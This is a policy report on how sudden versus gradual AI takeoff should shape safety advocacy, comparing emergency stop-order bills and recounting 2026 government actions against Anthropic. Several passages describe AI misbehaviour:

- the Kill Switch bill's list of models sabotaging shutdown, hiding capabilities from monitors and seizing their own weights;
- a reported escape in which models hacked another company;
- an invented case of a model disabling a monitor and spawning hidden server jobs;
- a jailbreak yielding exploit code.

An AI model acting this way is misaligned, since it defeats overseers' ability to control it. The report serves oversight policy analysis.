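# AI policy for sudden and gradual takeoff: which measures to ask for, and how to divide advocacy between them

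## What are sudden and gradual takeoff, and why would policy depend on which one comes?

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks to AI that far exceeds it. Nobody knows how long it would take, and estimates range from days to decades. Policy depends on the speed because a legislature with ten years can pass a weak law, watch it fail and fix it, while one with ten weeks has to rely on the powers, staff and plans it already has.

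Groups that campaign on AI safety have to choose their demands before they know which case they are in. A *policy ask* is a specific measure that such a group presses a government to adopt. Some asks suit an emergency: an order that stops a dangerous model within hours, or a rule that no company may release a model without official approval. Other asks do their work slowly. Courts settle who pays for an injury, engineers revise a technical standard, an agency collects accident reports until it can see a pattern. A group with six staff and two friendly legislators can't push all of these at once, and an ask that would be invaluable if AI leapt ahead in one summer might be close to useless over a slow decade. (The reverse holds too.)

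### Speed and date

The time scales used here come from a short 2014 essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord for the Global Priorities Project. They measured takeoff from the first AI near human level to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. *Sudden* and *gradual* takeoff are the same two cases, defined relative to the pace of lawmaking. A takeoff is sudden if it ends before a normal cycle of legislation could run.

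They also offered, in brackets, a different endpoint: a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The two endpoints could be years apart, because a laboratory might have a vastly superhuman system long before hospitals, courts and building sites reorganise around it. Some disagreements about the speed of takeoff arise because people have different endpoints in mind, so this report defines takeoff as ending when the capability exists.

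Speed is also easy to confuse with date. An advocate who warns that human-level AI is two years away is predicting when takeoff will come, not how fast it will be. If AI reaches rough parity with people in 2028 but does not far surpass them until 2046, takeoff is early and slow. If it first reaches parity in the spring of 2046 and is far beyond human ability by that autumn, takeoff is late and fast. In the early, slow case, lawmakers have almost no time to prepare but eighteen years to correct their mistakes. In the late, fast case, they have two decades to prepare but only one summer to use whatever they prepared.

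It is also hard to say when takeoff starts, because the systems of 2026 are much better at some tasks than at others. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a standing test in which a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI model so that it runs faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. Yet when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People may therefore still be arguing about whether takeoff has begun when it is well under way.

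Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would be safer because safety researchers could study the actual systems instead of guessing what form they would take. Public concern would also spread, and work on the problem would grow with it, perhaps to hundreds of times what people had done before. They advised steering towards slow takeoffs while aiming safety research at fast ones. Lawmakers also learn from actual cases and from voters who have seen them, and a sudden takeoff would deprive them of both.

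### AI that does AI research

The main argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI could speed up AI research. To build a better model, people write code, run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. If AI takes over much of that work, the next model arrives sooner and does the same work better, which shortens the wait for its own successor. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a system designs and trains its successor without human involvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but it reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise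 a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, counts against this. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest stays at the same speed, the whole speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the whole goes only five times faster, because people still do the other fifth at the old pace. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once engineers produced more of it.

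Readers of Kwa's post on Anthropic's code figures worked through a stricter version. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each unit of code requires a fixed amount of that work, faster coding can at most double output. Anthropic reports eight times the output. So either the other work limits output less than this assumes, or much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before. Probably both are true, since Anthropic mentions long-deferred cleanup among the tasks its staff now hand to Claude.

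Besides staff time, AI progress is limited by the computing power that experiments need. Computing power requires chips and electricity, which depend on factories and grids. The limits are stronger outside the laboratory. Anthropic's examples are that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. But these outside limits slow the effects of AI, and would not stop a laboratory from crossing the capability line in a few months.

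The loop accelerates if each generation of models speeds up research by more than the next advance gets harder to find, and fades if it doesn't. In an invented example, the first new generation takes 12 months, each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each advance is 1.3 times as hard as the last. The waits then shrink from 12 months to 10.4 to 9, and the sixth generation takes less than six months. If each advance is instead 1.6 times as hard as the last, the waits grow, and the sixth generation takes more than sixteen months. A modest difference in how quickly advances get harder can therefore separate a sudden takeoff from a gradual one, and no public measurement gives that rate precisely.

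### The evidence of late 2026

METR produced the two findings that people cite most often for a fast takeoff. One concerns *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. By Anthropic's account, horizons previously doubled every seven months, and then every four. The current rate is about a tenfold rise in a year. If it continues, next year's models would complete tasks of nearly seven working weeks half the time.

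The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is also less clear what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in horizons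 took relatively little improvement in ability.

METR's other finding comes from inside a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The benchmark index behind the estimate gives 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

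METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence anyone has on the question, but outsiders cannot check most of it. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He relays METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence that bears most directly on how much harder each advance gets.

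A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, four months later. That delay is tolerable if takeoff lasts six years, but it would take up most of a six-month takeoff.

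Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, gave the *Financial Times* a seemingly different account on 29 November. According to a summary of the interview in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, though he did not claim that the loop runs on its own. The two statements can both be true, since AI might contribute a lot to each model while the whole process moves at about its old speed. Three more models had also followed Argon by the time of the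 interview, and Google may have had reasons to emphasise different things in a safety report and a newspaper interview.

OpenAI's progress is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures on code and experiments. By November, Udinmwen (2026) had reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Agents with this record are useful, but too unreliable to be left in charge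 of research.

Sceptics have emphasised such numbers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with projections from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real ones and 41 times longer than Google's. Different definitions of a task probably explain part of the gap, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, offers a likely cause. The acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can therefore reward it. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

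Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, base their position on that difference. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their own trials expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of society's transformation, which is one reason they put resilience at the centre of their programme. Their argument is about the economic finish line, and it would still hold if capabilities jumped suddenly in the laboratory. Narayanan (2026) had already limited this position in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" a discontinuity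 such as recursive self-improvement arrives.

The speed of takeoff remains uncertain. Every measurement above comes from before takeoff, on systems that are superhuman at some research chores but poor at choosing what to research, and the measurements don't show what happens once that weakness disappears. It may disappear soon. Anthropic showed its models 129 real moments at which a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and the share in which the model proposed the better next step rose from 51% to 64% between November 2025 and April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The headline trend is also not enough by itself for a sudden takeoff. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about threefold in half a year, so a takeoff of that length would need either further acceleration or a surprisingly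 small distance between human level and far beyond it. The evidence of 2026 makes a sudden takeoff much harder to dismiss than it was two years ago, but a gradual one is still entirely possible, so an advocacy group has to plan for both.

### Four tests for a policy ask

A group that cannot know whether takeoff will be sudden or gradual can still work out how each measure it asks for would work in either case. That depends mostly on four properties of the measure.

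- **Lead time** runs from the day a group starts pressing for a measure until the measure affects what developers do. It includes the campaign, the vote, the rule-writing and the hiring. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with most duties due later still.
- **Speed of action** is the time the measure needs once it is in force. An order to switch off a model might act in an hour. A fine might follow the offence by three years.
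- **Dependence on visible harm**: some measures do nothing until something has gone wrong in public. A court generally wants an injured party. Other measures apply to every model, harmful or not, or can respond to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm and did not.
- **Dependence on courts and agencies that keep up**: a measure may be quick on paper and still wait on a judge's calendar, or on an office with four engineers.

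Lead time matters relative to when takeoff happens, while the other three matter relative to how fast it is. So a long lead time doesn't rule out a measure for a sudden takeoff, if somebody starts work on it early enough.

In an invented example, a small group wants a law requiring every frontier developer to bring in an outside auditor within 90 days of first using a new model for its own AI research. (Such use inside the company is called *internal deployment*, whether or not the model ever goes on sale.) The auditor reports to an agency, which may order limits on the model's use, and the developer may appeal to a court. The campaign opens in January 2027. A legislator introduces the bill that September, the president signs it in June 2028, the agency publishes its audit standards in December 2029, and the first audits begin in July 2030. The lead time from the start of the campaign to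 the first audits is three and a half years, which is not a pessimistic estimate.

Suppose a six-month takeoff begins on 1 March 2028, while the bill is in committee. The president signs the bill in June, halfway through the takeoff. When the takeoff ends on 31 August, the agency has a name and perhaps a director, but the first audit is still 22 months away.

Now suppose a six-year takeoff begins on the same day. The first auditors arrive 28 months in, late but with most of the period ahead of them. In February 2031 the agency orders a developer to limit a model. The developer appeals and wins a year later because the law never defined "research". Congress fixes the definition in January 2033. The law is a clumsy success, as most regulation is, because the fixed version applies for the last fourteen months of the takeoff, which ends in March 2034, and even the faulty version has given the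 agency years of audit reports on the most capable systems in the world.

If the six-month takeoff starts in March 2031 instead, the group has had enough lead time, because the law is in force and the auditors are at work, but the law acts too slowly. The developer puts a new model on research duty on 1 March. That model helps to build a better one by April, which helps to build another by May. The auditors finish their audit of the March model on 30 May. The agency issues an order at the end of June, the developer appeals, and the court sets a hearing for October. The law fails because the process of audit, order and appeal takes longer than the takeoff.

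Changing one word would alter that result. If the auditor had to finish *before* the developer used the model for research, no model could join the loop unexamined, and each audit would slow the takeoff. But the 90-day wait would also apply to every model during the six-year takeoff, when most of the waits would achieve little, and the measure would be much harder to get through Congress. The four tests therefore apply to an ask's wording, not its label.

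### A first sorting

Six kinds of proposed measure dominate the debate, and the tests divide them into two groups. The groupings below are first guesses based on each measure's design, and don't yet account for how governments and companies behave when someone tries to use it.

| Kind of ask | Lead time | Speed of action | Needs visible harm first? | Needs courts and agencies that keep up? | First placement |
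|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order to stop, limit or withdraw a model | Years for a new power, none for an existing one | Hours to days | No, if evidence of danger is enough | Somewhat: a court may suspend the order | Sudden |
| Shutdown capacity, the ability to carry out a stop order | Months to years of engineering and drills | Hours | No | Little | Sudden |
| Pre-deployment licensing, approval before release or training | Years | Immediate: no approval, no release | No | Yes: examiners must match the pace of new models | Sudden, if in place beforehand |
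| Liability for harm | Short where existing law applies | Years per case, though fear of a suit may act sooner | Mostly yes | Yes, courts above all | Gradual |
| Technical standards | Years | Months to years, as companies adopt them | No | Yes: standards bodies must keep revising | Gradual |
| Incident reporting | One to several years | Days for a report, years for a pattern | Yes, or at least near misses | Yes: someone must read the reports and act | Gradual |

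Emergency measures can act quickly and don't have to wait for harm, but they take years to prepare. A government can use a stop order within a day only if people wrote the power into law and built the switch years earlier. A group that waits to see whether takeoff is sudden before it asks for emergency powers will ask too late. Measures for gradual takeoff can wait a little longer, since a standard adopted in the second year of a six-year takeoff still has four years to work. But they improve only with use, so each year of delay loses a year of cases and corrections.

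The placements of licensing and liability look especially weak. Licensing suits a sudden takeoff because holding a model back requires no new decision, but it depends on an agency testing models as fast as companies produce them, which would be difficult in a sudden takeoff. Liability is in the gradual column because judgments take years, but a company that expects to lose a lawsuit may change its conduct long before a judge rules, and then the speed of the courts would matter much less than the table implies. The emergency order's place at the top is also doubtful, because it is based on a figure of "hours to days", which holds only if the government has legal authority to act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

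## Could a government lawfully order a dangerous model stopped within days?

The U.S. government probably could, but only by stretching a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two new Anthropic models, and the company suspended access for every user. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government now has the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. But no federal statute explicitly gives an official that power, and the powers the government must use instead work much better against some uses of a model than others.

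### The powers that already exist

LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a memorandum from a legal research group, ranks existing US powers by their usefulness for overseeing AI. Its most promising group consists of the Defense Production Act, the export rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. Most of these powers are poorly suited to the narrower task of stopping a model.

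The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from industry. It would help officials find out what a model can do, but it gives them no obvious power to order the model shut down. The emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, so they fit poorly if a model escapes from a data centre in Texas. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and generally needs a judge to stop one quickly. Funding conditions bind only the companies that take the money. LawAI ranks several older laws lower, including the Atomic Energy Act and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets a president close radio stations in a national emergency.

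The export rules worked quickly in June, but partly by accident. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Commerce restricted access only for foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. A developer with a good identity check could have kept serving Americans, and presumably could also have let its American researchers keep using the model inside the company. The export rules, the only borrowed power with a track record, would therefore be least effective against internal deployment, where a sudden takeoff would most likely happen.

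Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026. But the power was not designed for emergencies. The article sets no timetable in hours or days, and the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the provider first. Restriction, withdrawal and recall also concern the European market, so a model used only inside a Californian laboratory could probably keep running.

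### What an order must settle in advance

A law that creates a stop order has to settle in advance which official decides, what evidence that official needs, and whether courts review the order before or after it is issued, because an emergency is a bad time to work out who is in charge. The law also has to say when the order ends. An order with no end date can become a ban that nobody voted for, but a developer can wait out a very short one.

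The size of the penalty also matters. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a developer that earns more than that from a model would make more money by defying the order and paying the fine.

Three proposals from 2026 are detailed enough to compare on these points. Two are bills in the U.S. House of Representatives. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines emergency orders with audits and reporting duties. Anthropic wrote the third proposal and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms.

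| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as Stanciuc describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 | Leaked 16 October 2026; the company promises a partial rewrite |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| What they must find | A listed kind of incident has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
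| Courts | After the order; the developer has 60 days to petition | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before any order |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Presumably for the court to set |
| Cost of defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison if wilful | Presumably contempt of court |

The FRONTIER Act has a smaller fine than the AI Kill Switch Act but is probably the stronger deterrent, because shareholders pay a fine, whereas an executive who wilfully defies a FRONTIER order, or tells others to, could go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to enforce the order, and the court must do so if the developer has violated it or is about to. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposes a fine, though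 it can also refer a case to the Attorney General. It can fine a company up to $2 million a day for the lesser offence of having no switch.

A fourth proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November, when the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the legislative text. The act would include "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which suggests a test based on future harm, as in the FRONTIER Act.

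Congress had passed none of these by late November. In August, Lieu was pressing for his bill to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But in September, Semafor reported that only an unpublished Senate draft by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said the draft was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover a runaway research model. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

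### An incident or a forecast

Lieu and Moran wrote their emergency power for something that has already gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of incident:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
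- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or by getting unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Only the third requires damage, so the power reaches near misses. It doesn't reach predictions. If a test shows on Monday that a model could take down a power grid, the Secretary has no authority until the model does something on the list, and does it outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, in a controlled setting, to find its faults.)

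That exclusion might cover the event that preceded the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Roll Call reports that OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the hack was part of structured testing and so not a covered incident. The government could reply that a test is over once the model leaves the test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

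A second gap is that the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover new models or models used only internally. A company falls under the Act if it operates a model that cost more than $100 million in computing, offers "such technology" to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the Act doesn't cover a system that the developer uses only for its own research, because it has no customers, or a model launched this spring, because it earned nothing last year. Both are covered if the phrase means the company's large models in general. CISA must revise these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment, so it could close the gap, but an advocate would do better to ask the sponsors to close it now.

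The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before harm occurs, but the Secretary must first find a "present or impending" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading human control. The Act covers any developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. The Secretary can restrict development and internal use as well as release, so an order could stop a training run.

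An order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations. That would break part of the research loop that might drive a sudden takeoff, because a developer couldn't evade the order by training a new model on what the stopped one produced. But the order might not cover a successor if the stopped model only wrote the successor's code and designed its experiments, because the successor wouldn't have been trained on the stopped model's outputs in the ordinary sense.

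Each trigger covers a case that the other could miss. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and then did nothing, the copying alone would trigger the kill switch bill, but the Secretary of Commerce would have to explain how an idle copy threatens 50 lives. If a model had never misbehaved but could design a pathogen for anyone who asked, Commerce could act, but Homeland Security would have to wait until it did. A group with access to either bill's sponsors could ask them to add the other trigger, which would take a paragraph of drafting.

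### The argument over the court

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to rule before a model could be stopped. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on. A sensible judge would presumably consider that anyway, but a developer's lawyer could use the omission to argue against an order.

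This is narrower than Anthropic's earlier position. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that government should have the power to stop, or at least discourage, the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. It also warned against making such powers too broad.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court-first design by comparing it with how courts now handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it. He points out that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary restraining order from a judge without first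 notifying the employer, so in practice the dangerous work stops before the dispute is argued. He wants the same for AI. He adds that frontier AI is more dangerous than an ordinary factory hazard, and that a mistake with it might be impossible to undo.

Whether officials should wait for a court before stopping a model depends heavily on how large the disaster could be. Suppose a stop costs the developer and its customers *C* per day, a court takes *d* days to act, and the disaster would cost *H*. Stopping at once is worth it if the chance that the disaster happens during the wait, and that a stop would prevent it, is greater than *C* × *d* / *H*. With an invented *C* of $50 million and a wait of six days, the stop costs $300 million. For a disaster of $1 billion, the threshold in both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, officials would need to think the chance was above 30%, so waiting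 for a judge looks reasonable. For a disaster of $100 billion, the figure falls to 0.3%, and waiting looks reckless. People who expect disasters of such different sizes will therefore disagree about waiting for a judge even if they agree on everything else.

The formula leaves out the harm a government could do by stopping models for bad reasons. That harm is the best argument for involving a court, and Anthropic had a new reason to make that argument in the autumn of 2026. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from an executive branch that had already singled it out.

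The FRONTIER Act addresses the same fear differently. The first order is provisional and expires after 45 days. During that time the developer can have a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires written findings and expires after 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts. A court can strike down a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

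The same section of the bill would also become the only authority under which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. But the limit depends on the stated reason, so an administration that cited ordinary national security concerns instead might avoid it.

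Anthropic's draft has a similar exclusivity rule, but its scope is unclear. Stanciuc reports that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino, in the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, says it leaves national security powers and export controls in place. The rewrite will have to settle this, because a law that replaced the borrowed powers with only a petition could make the government slower to stop a model than it is now.

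The proposals also differ in what they leave to the states. By Hashim's account, Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but its exclusivity rule binds only federal officials. California could therefore probably still create its own emergency power under the FRONTIER Act, but not under Anthropic's draft. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. A state emergency power matters most if Congress passes nothing, which at the end of 2026 is a real possibility.

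### One Friday under two laws

Suppose that at 4 pm on a Friday, a developer calls the Commerce Department. A model that it uses only for internal research has disabled a monitor and started jobs on rented servers that the company can't account for. Engineers have killed the jobs they found but don't know whether they found them all. The company wants to keep the model's other copies running because a large training run depends on them, but Commerce wants everything shut down. The model is skilled at hacking, so officials can plausibly argue that an escaped copy might cause a billion dollars of damage.

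The legal deadlines below come from the FRONTIER Act, and the other times are guesses about people working quickly.

| Time | Order first (FRONTIER Act) | Court first (Anthropic's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 pm | The developer calls. | The developer calls. |
| Friday, 7 pm | The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and writes down why there is no time for advance notice. | Lawyers start the petition and look for engineers who can swear to the facts. |
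| Friday, 9 pm | Commerce serves the order, which binds the developer at once. | Officials can only ask the developer to stop. |
| Saturday, 2 pm | The developer gets its chance to fix the problem. | Commerce files with the judge on weekend duty. |
| Saturday, 8 pm | The model is off, if the developer has obeyed. | At best, the judge grants a temporary order after a hearing by telephone. |
| Monday | Congress receives a copy of the order. | If the judge wanted more evidence, both sides file it. |
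| Thursday, 3 pm | The developer is preparing for its hearing. | The judge rules after weighing the harm to the developer and its users. |

Going to court adds 23 hours if everything goes well and nearly six days if the judge is careful. The faster timeline also depends on the draft allowing an ordinary temporary order.

These delays matter more for an escaped model than for the research loop, which is slower. An escaped copy could spread in an hour, so even the Friday evening order may come too late. In a six-month takeoff with a new generation each month, losing a day matters little, but six days is a fifth of the time between generations. A court that ruled within a week could still interrupt such a takeoff, though it would be nearly useless against an escape.

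The order-first law also sets deadlines after the first weekend. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all the time allowed, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed, so a badly staffed department that missed one deadline could be left with no order in force.

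The AI Kill Switch Act would be about as fast, provided that it covers a model with no outside customers. The developer would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and the order would stand if no reply came. The Act's weak point is its reporting deadline, which gives a developer 15 days after learning of an incident. The company in this example could therefore lawfully have kept quiet until Saturday two weeks later.

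All of these designs depend on somebody telling the government about the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, and evaluators in Anthropic's draft would have the same deadline. That is longer than the best-case delay in court. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory may be the government's only source inside it. Hashim notes that evaluators certify themselves in Anthropic's draft. If an advocacy group wins the order-first argument but doesn't get the reporting deadlines shortened, it will save only a day in a process that can waste two weeks.

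### What the power is worth if takeoff is gradual

A stop order would still be useful if takeoff were gradual and lasted a decade. Models were breaking into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, before any takeoff had clearly begun, and more capable models will presumably cause worse emergencies whether takeoff is fast or slow. Over years of use, courts could decide what "imminent" means, and Congress could fix gaps like the one about structured testing. Officials might rarely need to issue an order, because a developer that knows they can has a good reason to fix a fault when the Commerce Department asks.

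But most problems in a gradual takeoff would not be emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the harm must be impending and come from a single incident. A model that makes fraud slightly easier each month would never meet that test, however large the total harm. Renewing an emergency order again and again is also a poor way to handle a lasting danger. To keep a model off the market for five years, the Secretary would have to make a new finding about twenty times, and Congress should have written an ordinary rule long before then.

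A slow takeoff also gives more administrations the chance to misuse the power, and gives courts more time to correct any misuse. The expiry dates and the hearing are therefore more valuable than in a six-month takeoff, when the first provisional order alone could cover a quarter of the period.

The power is therefore useful in both cases, but much more useful if takeoff is sudden, and then only if Congress has already passed it. It could also be ready to use sooner than most asks. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on new regulations or licensed evaluators, so the Secretary could in principle use it on the day the President signs the bill. The audits in the same bill would have to wait for licensing rules, which Commerce would have up to 180 days to write. If supporters have to compromise to pass the bill, they can give up many of the provisions around the emergency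 section and still have a working stop order, though the Secretary would then know much less about when to use it.

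## What happened when the US government used existing powers against an AI company?

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used laws written for other purposes against Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models offline within hours, then withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. The other case began in February, when the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) tried to stop Anthropic from doing government work after a dispute over contract terms. One federal court has found that campaign illegal, and another has upheld a measure that resulted from it. Anyone who asks Congress for a new emergency power has to take both cases into account, because officials like these would hold that power.

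### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

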